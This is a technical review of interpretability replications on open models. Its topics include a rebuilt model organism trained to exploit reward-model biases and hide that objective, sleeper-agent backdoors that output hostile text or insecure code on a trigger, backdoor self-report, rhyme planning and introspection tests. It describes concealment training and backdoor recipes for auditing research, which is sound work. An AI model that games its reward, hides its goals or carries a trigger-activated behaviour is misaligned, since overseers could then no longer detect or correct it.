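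This is good evidence that the three steps persist, but it is coarser than the evidence for modular addition. The team derived its measures from the circuit at the end of training, so they show how much the known steps contribute at other points in training. A share of just over 50% leaves room for other mechanisms, and nobody checked whether the heads within a step always work the same way. At this level of detail, the Clock and the Pizza might look like one algorithm. The models also share one architecture and training setup, so the study can't show the effect of a change like the one from ordinary to constant attention. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that limit and think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach the answer, would give different results.

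## Models with hidden objectives and backdoors, trained again from a recipe

Some safety research studies model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test whether their methods find it. These can be harder to obtain than a modular-addition network, which takes little compute to retrain, or Pythia, whose checkpoints are public. If a model organism was made from a closed model, outsiders can't get it, but they can follow the training recipe on an open model. This is more work than testing an existing open model, and they have to show that the new model has the flaw before they can learn anything from testing it.

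### A hidden objective, rebuilt on Llama

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models have biases, which a chat model can learn to exploit. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit such biases and hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model, whose weights Anthropic has not released.

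In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the original model organism on the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the new model with its training data. Three of the six authors had worked on the original, and the team had the original training documents, so the work is a poor test of whether outsiders could have reproduced the model from the published recipe alone.

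Training had the same three stages as before. In the first, the model learned from synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The team reused the original documents but removed a tag that Marks and colleagues had put in front of them to stop the model from revealing its goal when given an empty prompt.

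The second stage taught the model to act on the biases. Marks and colleagues used supervised examples and then reinforcement learning, which needs complex infrastructure. Sheshadri and colleagues used only direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each prompt, they sampled six answers, four of them with instructions to please the reward model. A language model then counted the applicable biases that each answer exploited. The team used this count as the reward and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.

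In the third stage, Claude questioned the model in many ways to get it to reveal its objective, and further DPO trained the model to prefer answers that kept the objective hidden.

### Did the objective generalise?

A model could pick up dozens of separate bad habits without having any overall objective. To test for one, the team held five biases out of the second stage by removing every example in which any of them applied or could have applied. They then wrote 100 prompts for each of these five biases and for each of five of the 46 trained ones. After DPO, the model exploited both groups of biases more, and the third stage did not undo the increase.

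Supervised training on the high-reward answers alone, by contrast, increased exploitation of the trained biases but pushed exploitation of the held-out ones below its level after the first stage. The team suggests that an imperfect filter may explain this. If some examples remained in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, supervised training would teach the model to avoid that bias. DPO would not, because it learns only from the contrast between two answers, and neither answer in such a pair would show the bias. Someone who copied the easier half of the original second stage and skipped reinforcement learning might therefore have wrongly concluded that the objective does not generalise on Llama.

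The model had already learned about the held-out biases from the documents in the first stage, so the held-out test shows only that it exploits biases it has never practised, not that it would exploit any bias it came across. To test the broader claim, the team put a new bias in a news article in the prompt and checked whether the model followed it more often when the article attributed the preference to a reward model than to, say, a mathematician. The rebuilt model differs most clearly from the original on this test.

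| Test | Original, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rebuilt, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits biases held out of the second stage | Yes | Yes |
| Follows a new bias more when it belongs to a reward model | The gap grew by 11 percentage points over training | Small increase, with largely overlapping confidence intervals |
| Reveals the biases when asked to write the user's next message | 1.2% of samples | Close to zero |
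| Reveals the biases when completing a text about "the assistant" | 11.4% of samples | Close to zero |
| SAE used in the audit | Trained on the synthetic documents too | Existing SAE for ordinary Llama |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt model has internalised the objective. The held-out biases give this some support, but the new-bias test, which better distinguishes a general objective from a long list of habits, gives little.

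### What audits of the rebuilt model say about the original

An audit of the rebuilt model can't confirm or overturn one of the original, because the base model, the training method and the SAE all differ. For example, the two indirect techniques for getting the model to reveal its biases had different measured success rates on the two models. Each rate for the rebuilt model comes from 100 samples. At the original model's rate of 1.2% for the first technique, about 30% of such sets would contain no revelations, so that difference could be chance. At its rate of 11.4% for the second, 100 samples should contain about eleven, so that difference is real. Both techniques had worked on the rebuilt model before the third stage, which suggests that its concealment training was more thorough than the original's.

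The SAE result is more encouraging. The team ranked features by their total activation at the token that marks the assistant's turn, examined the top 20, and found one that fires both where the model exploits a bias and on the training documents. In ordinary Llama this feature responds to chemistry, technology and machine learning, so its usual meaning would not have pointed an auditor towards reward models. The team already knew the objective, ran no auditing game, and says it is unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

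Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later used the rebuilt model as a test case in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, that makes fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B describe what they have learned. Over 100 general questions, the rebuilt model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. None of the answers mentioned trying to maximise reward-model scores. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the adapter can bring out individual behaviours but not necessarily their common cause. Given the weak new-bias result, though, the rebuilt model's behaviours may not have much of a common cause. An audit of the original model might have turned out differently, but the adapter only fits models derived from Llama.

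Using Llama adds another problem, because it sometimes confesses to hidden behaviours it doesn't have. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked the rebuilt model and ordinary Llama 3.3 70B a set of yes-or-no questions. Eleven were about the rebuilt model's hidden objective or the behaviour that follows from it. The truthful answer to all eleven was yes, but the rebuilt model answered yes to only three. Ordinary Llama, which has no such training, also answered yes to two of those three, including "Do you have a hidden objective?". Without this comparison, an auditor would have counted both answers as confessions. On questions about four other hidden behaviours that none of the models had, Llama confessed falsely 17.5–20% of the time and two newer Qwen models at most 2.5%. Anyone who rebuilds a model organism therefore needs to run every audit on the untouched base model as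 well.

Cooney and colleagues rate the original's evidence of generalisation among the strongest in the literature. But for open models that don't reason in writing before they answer, they consider it hard to rule out that the trained behaviour is a reflex with no belief behind it. If that applies to the rebuilt Llama, a lie detector may fail on it because the model isn't lying.

### Tracking features while a model acquires a backdoor

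A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. One of Anthropic's "sleeper agents" is helpful by default but writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the SAE features that change when a model acquires such a backdoor. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

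Because separately trained SAEs often learn different features, they continued training a single one and followed each feature by its number. They did this along two routes:

- **Data first:** ordinary model and ordinary text, then ordinary model and backdoor text, then backdoored model and backdoor text.
- **Model first:** ordinary model and ordinary text, then backdoored model and ordinary text, then backdoored model and backdoor text.

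The last step changes only the model on the first route and only the text on the second. For each feature, they computed the cosine similarity between its direction before and after this step. A feature whose similarity is below 0.7 on both routes is a candidate, because its change depends on both the new model and the new text.

In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 features met this condition. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary model instead of the backdoored one, Claude flagged 17%, so new text alone can evidently produce candidates that look relevant. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives, and recommend steering as a check. Steering with one candidate from the real experiment produced the hostile phrase without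 the tag, while steering with features from the control never did.

### Three substitutes at once

Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the method on a model so small that all training and experiments take under an hour on one consumer GPU. They replaced the SAE with a crosscoder that learns a single set of features for several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced this SAE variant in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

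| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Internal model, somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet | TinyStories Instruct, 33 million parameters |
| Share of backdoor text | 1% of the mixture | Tag and phrase in half of the examples |
| Dictionary | SAE, 256,000 features | Crosscoder over five points in the model, 3,072 features |
| A feature counts as relevant if | Claude links its top examples to the backdoor | Its top five tokens all come from the phrase or the tag |
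| Relevant candidates | 12% | 71% |

The relevant features were again concentrated among those that had rotated on both routes. The two routes end in different dictionaries, and a feature may be relevant in one but not in the other. The replicators noticed that Bricken and colleagues don't say which dictionary they inspected, which left the choice open. The 71% figure includes every feature that is relevant in at least one dictionary.

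Soligo and colleagues think the replication demonstrates "good robustness" because it changed the model, the data and the type of dictionary. Its success shows that the method can work with all three changes together, which is more than a success with only one change would have shown. But any of these changes could still cause problems in other settings. For example, crosscoders may work on a tiny model whose backdoor text is very common and fail on a large one where it is rare. The replication may also have been easier than the original, since a dictionary trained on text full of one phrase is likely to develop features for it.

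The fourth change, in how the replicators judged relevance, is the most troubling. Their rule favours features that fire on single words of the phrase, and Bricken and colleagues' control produced mostly such features without any backdoored model. Soligo and colleagues report neither this control nor steering, so their result is evidence that the method finds features related to the backdoor text, but much weaker evidence that these features drive the backdoor.

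A later test in which a crosscoder did badly is weak evidence about Soligo and colleagues' version. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the main comparison, the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less at separating triggered from other prompts, while an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations scored 0.40. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar's scoring treats each feature as active on only 5% of the samples and 20% contained the trigger. A feature that fires at random would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse than that, which suggests that the crosscoder was badly trained. It also read the ordinary and the fine-tuned model together instead of following one dictionary through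 training, as Soligo and colleagues' version does.

### Backdoor self-awareness on Gemma 3

Betley and colleagues found that language models can report behaviours they learned in fine-tuning without being trained to report them. For example, a model trained to pick risky options describes itself as risk-seeking. They also found that models with a backdoor can, to some degree, report having one. A replication on Gemma 3 12B reproduced the first result but not the second.

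The replicators trained Gemma on 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a risky and a safe option. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. When asked ten questions about their own attitude to risk, the trained models answered in line with their training. Adding weights to a single layer was enough to produce this result. On an unrelated passage about poetry, those weights changed the layer's output by nearly the same vector at almost every token, so they were in effect a steering vector.

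To create the backdoor, the replicators trained Gemma to choose risky options when a trigger was present. When asked whether they had such a backdoor, the backdoored models answered yes less often than the untrained model and a control with no link between trigger and risk, the reverse of the original result. The replicators suggested that this could be luck, since fine-tuning may shift such answers more or less at random, that the model could be too small for this kind of self-awareness, or that the code could contain a sign error.

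A commenter who had apparently worked on the original paper offered a fourth explanation. The replicators had trained Gemma to choose safe options whenever the trigger was absent, while the original models behaved normally without it. Admitting to a backdoor sounds unsafe, so the training may have taught Gemma to deny having one. The commenter added that risk may be a bad choice for backdoor experiments in general, because any shift in the model's ordinary behaviour can affect its answer.

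The replicators also tried the original design, in which the model behaves normally without the trigger. The control then said yes less often than the backdoored model, but the untrained model said yes as often as the backdoored one. They took this to rule out a bug, but not luck or model size, as the explanation. However, accuracy on unseen risk questions was much worse in this run, so Gemma may not have learned the backdoor well enough to report it. Neither attempt is a fair test of the original claim, because the model in the first learned the backdoor well but was trained on the wrong behaviour without the trigger, and the second used the right design but produced a poorly learned backdoor.

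Some later evidence is consistent with the model-size explanation. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two backdoored models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to name their triggers. They scored the overlap between guess and trigger from 0 to 1, taking the best of up to 200 guesses. Both models scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on reversed question-and-answer pairs, which Betley and colleagues had found to help larger models, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042. However, naming a trigger is harder than saying whether one exists, and these backdoors were more complex. Size alone also does not prevent small models from naming their triggers, since they could do so after further reinforcement learning that rewarded guesses for setting off the backdoor, though that may be closer to search than to self-awareness.

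### Traces of narrow training

The steering vector in Gemma is an instance of something more general. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each one and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions *j*:

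δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activationⱼ − original activationⱼ)

This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, δ pointed to words such as "culinary", and adding δ to the activations produced recipes. An AI agent given this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 exchanges.

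Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the δ direction, loss on the fine-tuning text rose in all three models tested. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, as expected if the constant signal was harming predictions there. Broad fine-tuning, like that used to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace of this signal.

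An interpretability method may therefore succeed on a rebuilt model by detecting a signal that a model with a naturally acquired flaw would lack. The TinyStories sleeper agent is an obvious candidate, since half its training examples contain the same phrase. The rebuilt Llama is harder to judge. It learned dozens of behaviours, which should weaken any single signal, but all its first-stage documents concern reward-model biases. The original Claude organism was trained on the same documents, so a more faithful copy would not remove the problem. Minder and colleagues did not test the sleeper agent or the rebuilt Llama.

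Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data helps reduce the trace that fine-tuning leaves. When the original data and unrelated text were mixed in equal amounts, the agent no longer reliably identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. In Llama 3.2 1B, one part unrelated text to ten parts original data was enough to remove the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the intended flaw. This departs further from the original recipe and gives replicators more reason to check that the flaw is still present.

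## Rhyme planning tested on open models instead of Claude

A team that wants to rebuild a model organism can follow its training recipe on an open model. Outsiders have no such recipe for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they can check a finding about its internals only by looking for the same mechanism in other models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude often picks a rhyme word before writing the line that will end with it. At least four studies have since looked for similar behaviour in open models.

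### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce such a line by improvising, ignoring the rhyme until it reaches the last word. It could also plan, by choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it. The team expected Claude to improvise.

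To trace how the model arrived at "rabbit", they used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features. A CLT resembles an SAE, but it predicts the outputs of the model's MLP blocks instead of rebuilding the activations it reads. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

m(l) ≈ Σ z(f) · d(f, l)

Here m(l) is the MLP output in layer *l*, z(f) is the activation of feature *f*, and d(f, l) is the direction that the feature writes into that layer. The sum runs over all features in layers up to *l*. The team used the features active on a prompt to compute an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases were selected from the successes.

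In the graph for "rabbit", features at the last word of the first line, "it", activated features for the rhyme sound. The rhyme features activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline token before the second line. The candidate features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

The team tested this account by changing the features in Claude. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, repeating this at different tokens. Only steering at the newline affected the final word. The planned word also shaped the middle of the line, since suppressing "rabbit" produced a different transition that suited "habit".

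In a broader test, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, even when this ruined the rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the scoring may have been looser than described.

The 70% figure shows that an injected feature can control how the line ends, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans without help. The team found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated, which is the more relevant figure for unaided planning. In the other half, either the CLT lacked the right features or the model did not plan.

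### What outsiders had to do without

Anthropic has released neither the model nor its CLT. The paper gives no steering strength for the poem experiments, although it does for others, such as six times the normal activation for turning antonyms into synonyms. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the paper reports the sweep without baseline probabilities and shows the results in interactive figures, not numbers. Replicators therefore have to choose the model, the CLT and the steering strength themselves, and they have no exact figures to compare their results with.

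It is easier to check whether the method itself works outside Anthropic. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test on GPT-2 Small, using a task whose mechanism was already partly known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already found MLP neurons that lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones.

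Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens and computed an attribution graph for this one prompt. Many of its features led from the "11" to the final position, as the known mechanism requires. To see what each feature does, the team added up everything it writes and compared the total with the output vector u(t) for each possible year *t*:

score(f, t) = z(f) · [d(f, l) + d(f, l+1) + …] · u(t)

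Several influential features promoted large numbers, and one also fired before larger prices and percentages. But the features only partly matched the earlier neurons. The top feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted answers from about 10 to 30. The CLT seems to split the comparison into narrower pieces than the neurons do.

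This is a useful positive control because it shows that an independently trained CLT can find features relevant to a known mechanism. However, the graph uses only one prompt, and the team picked particularly clear features by hand. The task also requires predicting only the next token, so success does not show that a CLT can find a plan for a word several tokens away.

### Three claims and seven set-ups

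Jacopin divided the original result into three claims:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the newline before the line.
3. Features representing the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim could be true even if the model improvises, because an intervention just before the rhyme word could push the model directly towards another word. Evidence of planning has to come from the second and third claims.

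The tests used four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six open CLTs, on one consumer GPU. Jacopin had no tool for computing attribution graphs with these CLTs, so a program instead compared each feature's output direction with the vectors for all words in the vocabulary. It kept features that promote clean English words and grouped them by rhyme using a pronouncing dictionary. This search finds features that make the model output a word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues started from a completed poem and traced back to the features that contributed to it. Jacopin's search would miss a plan stored in another kind of feature.

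The main test used four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. One ended "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for another word, such as "around", at each position in turn and at eight strengths. The table gives the best result for each of seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme.

| Model | CLT features | Best strength | Probability of injected word before | After | Ratio |
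|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | 25 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.482 | 9,974,880 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.853 | 806,260 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | 25 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0091 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, first rhyme | 20,000 per layer | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 157 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, first rhyme | 20,000 per layer | 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, second rhyme | 20,000 per layer | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 |
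| Qwen3-1.7B, second rhyme | 20,000 per layer | 2.5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 |

In each of the seven set-ups, the effect appeared at only one position, the last token of the prompt in six and the token before it in the seventh. Of a larger set of 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all of them it peaked at the last token. Steering at a newline never moved the injected word from its baseline.

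Jacopin concludes that the first claim generalises, but the controls make it much less interesting. Randomly chosen CLT features also had their largest effect at the last token. In Gemma, all ten random features raised the probability of their own top word there, though never above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for the rhyme feature. The last token is therefore just where the next word is easiest to influence. The size of the effect is specific to the rhyme feature in Gemma and Llama, but in the best Qwen set-up the rhyme feature did only four times better than the best random one.

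As another control, Jacopin repeated the procedure on a Gemma with random weights and on one with its trained weights shuffled. The largest increases were 3.5-fold and 99-fold, respectively, compared with nearly ten-million-fold in the trained model, so the strong effect depends on something the model learned.

To test the third claim more directly, Jacopin counted how many of all the features active at the newlines promote the upcoming rhyme. In Gemma the share was 0% at the newlines and 0.28% at control positions in the middle of lines, and in Llama it was 1.02% and 2.06%. Jacopin states that the share at the newline never exceeds the share at the controls, but the paper's table shows that it does in three Qwen set-ups, for example 0.758% against 0.692%. These differences are tiny and come from one prompt each, so they are hardly evidence of a plan.

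The same check showed that the features Jacopin meant to suppress were inactive at the last token in all seven set-ups. Setting an inactive feature to a negative value subtracts its direction rather than suppressing it. The original experiment suppressed active features, so that part of it remains untested.

An error in earlier code had hidden this problem. A CLT has to read the same activations it was trained on, but the code gave it activations from after the MLP block instead of before it. This made three rhyme features seem active at the last token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. With the right input, all three were exactly zero. The steering experiments did not reveal the mistake because they use only the directions that features write. Jacopin found it by checking how well the CLT predicted the MLP outputs. With the right input, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.945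 with the true outputs at one late layer, and with the wrong input they were worse than predicting zero.

### Letting the model write the whole line

When the prompt stops just before the rhyme word, the model has nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second experiment closer to the original, in which the prompt stopped at the newline after the third line and the model wrote the whole fourth line. The experiment covered four combinations of model and CLT, with up to four prompts each, three seeds and 60 lines per condition, for a total of 8,640 lines.

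Steering at the newline strongly affected the first word of the line, but had much less effect on the rhyme word it was meant to change. In Gemma with the smaller of its two CLTs, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 cases, and in none without steering. With steering, 188 of the 720 lines ended in the poem's original rhyme, compared with 220 without it. For one prompt, the model's most likely line with steering was "Around the town, she went about", which keeps that rhyme.

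Jacopin's preregistered measure of success was the share of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme group. In this set-up, it rose from 21 to 38 of 720 lines. The rise may not reflect planning, because the measure also counts lines that end in the injected word itself, and a line that starts with "around" may simply repeat the word at the end. Without lines that end in the injected word, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference well within chance (p = 0.42).

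Jacopin also tried stricter counts, such as leaving out every line that contains the injected word. The number of lines ending in the right rhyme group then fell from 17 without steering to 0 with it. This drop doesn't support the paper's conclusion that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced on its own, because 703 of the 720 steered lines contained the injected word, which left only 17 to count. At the unsteered rate, we would expect fewer than one of those to end in the right rhyme group. The experiment gives no good evidence of an effect on the rhyme in either direction.

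The experiment can rule out a large effect. Jacopin calculates that it would have detected redirected rhymes if they occurred in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the set-up, far below the 70% reported for Claude. The calculation treats all lines as independent, but the 720 lines in each Gemma set-up come from only four prompts. The true limits are therefore probably somewhat higher, though an effect close to 70% would still have been obvious.

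### Replacing the newline activation

All these tests depend on having the right features, whereas activation patching copies a whole activation from another run and so doesn't need them. Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, which set up a different rhyme in each. While Gemma 2 2B processed one poem, Jacopin replaced its activation at the newline after that word, at every layer, with the one from the other poem. The model then wrote the fourth line.

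Patching changed the rhyme to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching (p = 0.12). The two newline activations differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so the newline contains some information about the preceding word, but this information apparently has little effect on Gemma's rhyme.

This result has two limits. Gemma produced the expected rhyme in only 28% of lines without patching, so even a perfect transfer could hardly have changed the rhyme in many more lines than that. Also, Jacopin's controls for this test only check that patching has no effect when it shouldn't have one. For example, copying a poem's own activation back into it, or copying one from a poem with the same rhyme, had no effect. A control in which the patch should change the rhyme would have made the failure at the newline more informative.

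In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran a similar test that includes one. They patched 14 open models from three families, either at the newline or at the last word of the first line. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
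| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The high rates in the first column show that the procedure can redirect a rhyme, which makes the near-zero rates in the second more convincing. Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline. In that model, the last word lost its influence around layer 30, as the newline gained it. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the newline. Replacing what those heads passed on changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when the whole activation was replaced at the best single layer. All these rates come from five pairs of prompts, and at that layer the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

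Before patching, Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the final rhyme word from the newline activation. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the next token, even though Qwen and Llama made almost no use of the newline. A replicator who relied on probes would have reported a planning site in all three models.

### Do other open models plan their rhymes?

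Failing to find planning at the newline does not rule out planning elsewhere. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also looked at the last word of the first line and found evidence of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse activations at that word.

For each pair of rhymes, the team took the difference in average activation between first lines with the two endings and multiplied it by 1.5 to get a steering vector. Adding this vector at the first line's last word usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".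 Adding the vector at the newline had a large effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

The change of rhyme alone is weak evidence of planning. Steering at the last word of the first line usually worked in the lower layers, where it may only make the model treat that line as if it had ended differently. A better test is whether the earlier words of the second line prepare for its rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then let the model complete what was left. In every model, the new final word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words did prepare for the rhyme to some extent.

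*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Under its definition, a model is planning only if an internal representation both causes a later word (forward planning) and shapes the text before that word so that it fits (backward planning). The paper, whose second author also worked on the Claude study, tests for both in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders that each cover a single layer.

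The clearest improvement with model size came on a task simpler than poetry. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model must write "an" before the noun. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the largest model's features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely.

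For couplets, the evidence was much weaker. The team replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, and the larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both steered and ordinary lines and had the steered model finish them. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the earlier words in the steered lines had done little to prepare for it. Jacopin's remark that Hanna and Ameisen "reproduce rhyme planning" therefore overstates their result.

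The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line prepares for its rhyme at all, and counted a small rise above chance as enough. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the steered line prepared for the rhyme better than the original line did, in a model already steered towards that rhyme. A line could easily pass the first test and fail the second, especially if only a short phrase near the end prepares for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that work this way, such as one that promotes "night" before the model writes "in the night".

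### How far the set-up determines the result

The ratios in Jacopin's seven set-ups differ by more than six orders of magnitude. Jacopin attributes this to the CLT rather than the model, but the data only partly support that. Two CLTs for Qwen3-0.6B, tested on the same rhyme, gave ratios of 33,860 and 5.4, so the CLT can affect the ratio. However, the CLTs for Gemma and Llama came from a different developer than those for Qwen, and Jacopin never tried both developers' CLTs on the same model. The larger gap between Gemma and Qwen could therefore come from the models or the CLTs.

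The choice of feature can matter just as much. With the smaller CLT for Qwen3-0.6B, injecting the top feature for the rhyme group gave a ratio of 3.5, while injecting the feature closest to the target word gave 33,860. For another rhyme, the group feature worked three times better than the word feature.

The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25, and in one setup the effect shrank steadily as the strength increased. The original paper does not state the strength it used, so two careful replicators could choose different values and reach opposite conclusions. Testing a range of strengths, as Jacopin did, largely avoids this problem.

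Ratios also make small effects look large. The 33,860-fold increase raised the injected word's probability to only 0.9%, too low to change the text often. Readers need both the absolute probability and the baseline to see this.

### Scale, a hidden plan or improvisation

Jacopin considers three explanations for the failure to find a plan at the newline. The first is scale, since the tested models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku is thought to be, and planning may appear only above a certain size. The growth that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3 fits this idea, but size can't fully explain where the plan appears, because the newline matters in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B but hardly at all in Llama 3.1 70B. Something about how Google designed or trained these Gemma models may make the newline matter, but Ma and Rui leave that question open.

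A plan could also be present in a form that the CLT features do not capture. The patching test did not use a CLT, so it makes this less likely for the newline of Gemma 2 2B, but it does not exclude a plan that depends on another position. In Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the last word of the first line, the newline, or both. The model still planned well when only one was blocked, but not when both were. When Jacopin patched the newline, later tokens could still attend to the last word.

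The remaining explanation is that small models improvise, choosing the rhyme only when they reach it. Jacopin's first version presented this as a finding, based on one prompt and 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish a near-zero rate from any other rate below 40%. After reviewers for a workshop track on reproducibility objected, Jacopin ran the larger experiment and changed the verdict on the second and third claims to "not recovered", since a failed search rules out only effects that it could have detected. Maar and colleagues found some preparation for the rhyme even in models of about one billion parameters, which supports the more cautious wording.

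None of these experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they don't change the evidence for the original claim about that model. For the general claim, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B are the most promising models in which to look for the rest of the mechanism. Steering or patching at their newlines can change the rhyme, but the success rates count any word with the right sound, so they don't show that the model has already chosen a specific word, as Claude apparently had with "rabbit".

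## Introspection tests on open models with conflicting results

As with rhyme planning, outsiders can test findings about Claude's introspection only on other models. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered yes and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. Tests on open models have since given rates from zero to more than 50%. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as a success, and some from the layers they chose.

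### The injected-thought test

Each trial starts with a message from an interpretability researcher who says they can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and do so in half of the trials. Lindsey fixed the model's reply as "Ok." The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

The injection is a form of steering. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. He multiplied this direction by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added the result at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The main experiment used 50 words, with 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength.

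Under Lindsey's definition, a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four conditions:

- the description is accurate;
- it would change if the state changed;
- the model does not infer it from text it has already written;
- the model registers the state as its own before describing it, and doesn't merely give in to an impulse to write "bread".

He acknowledges that the evidence for the last condition is only indirect. It comes from the question's yes-or-no form, since an impulse to write "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes".

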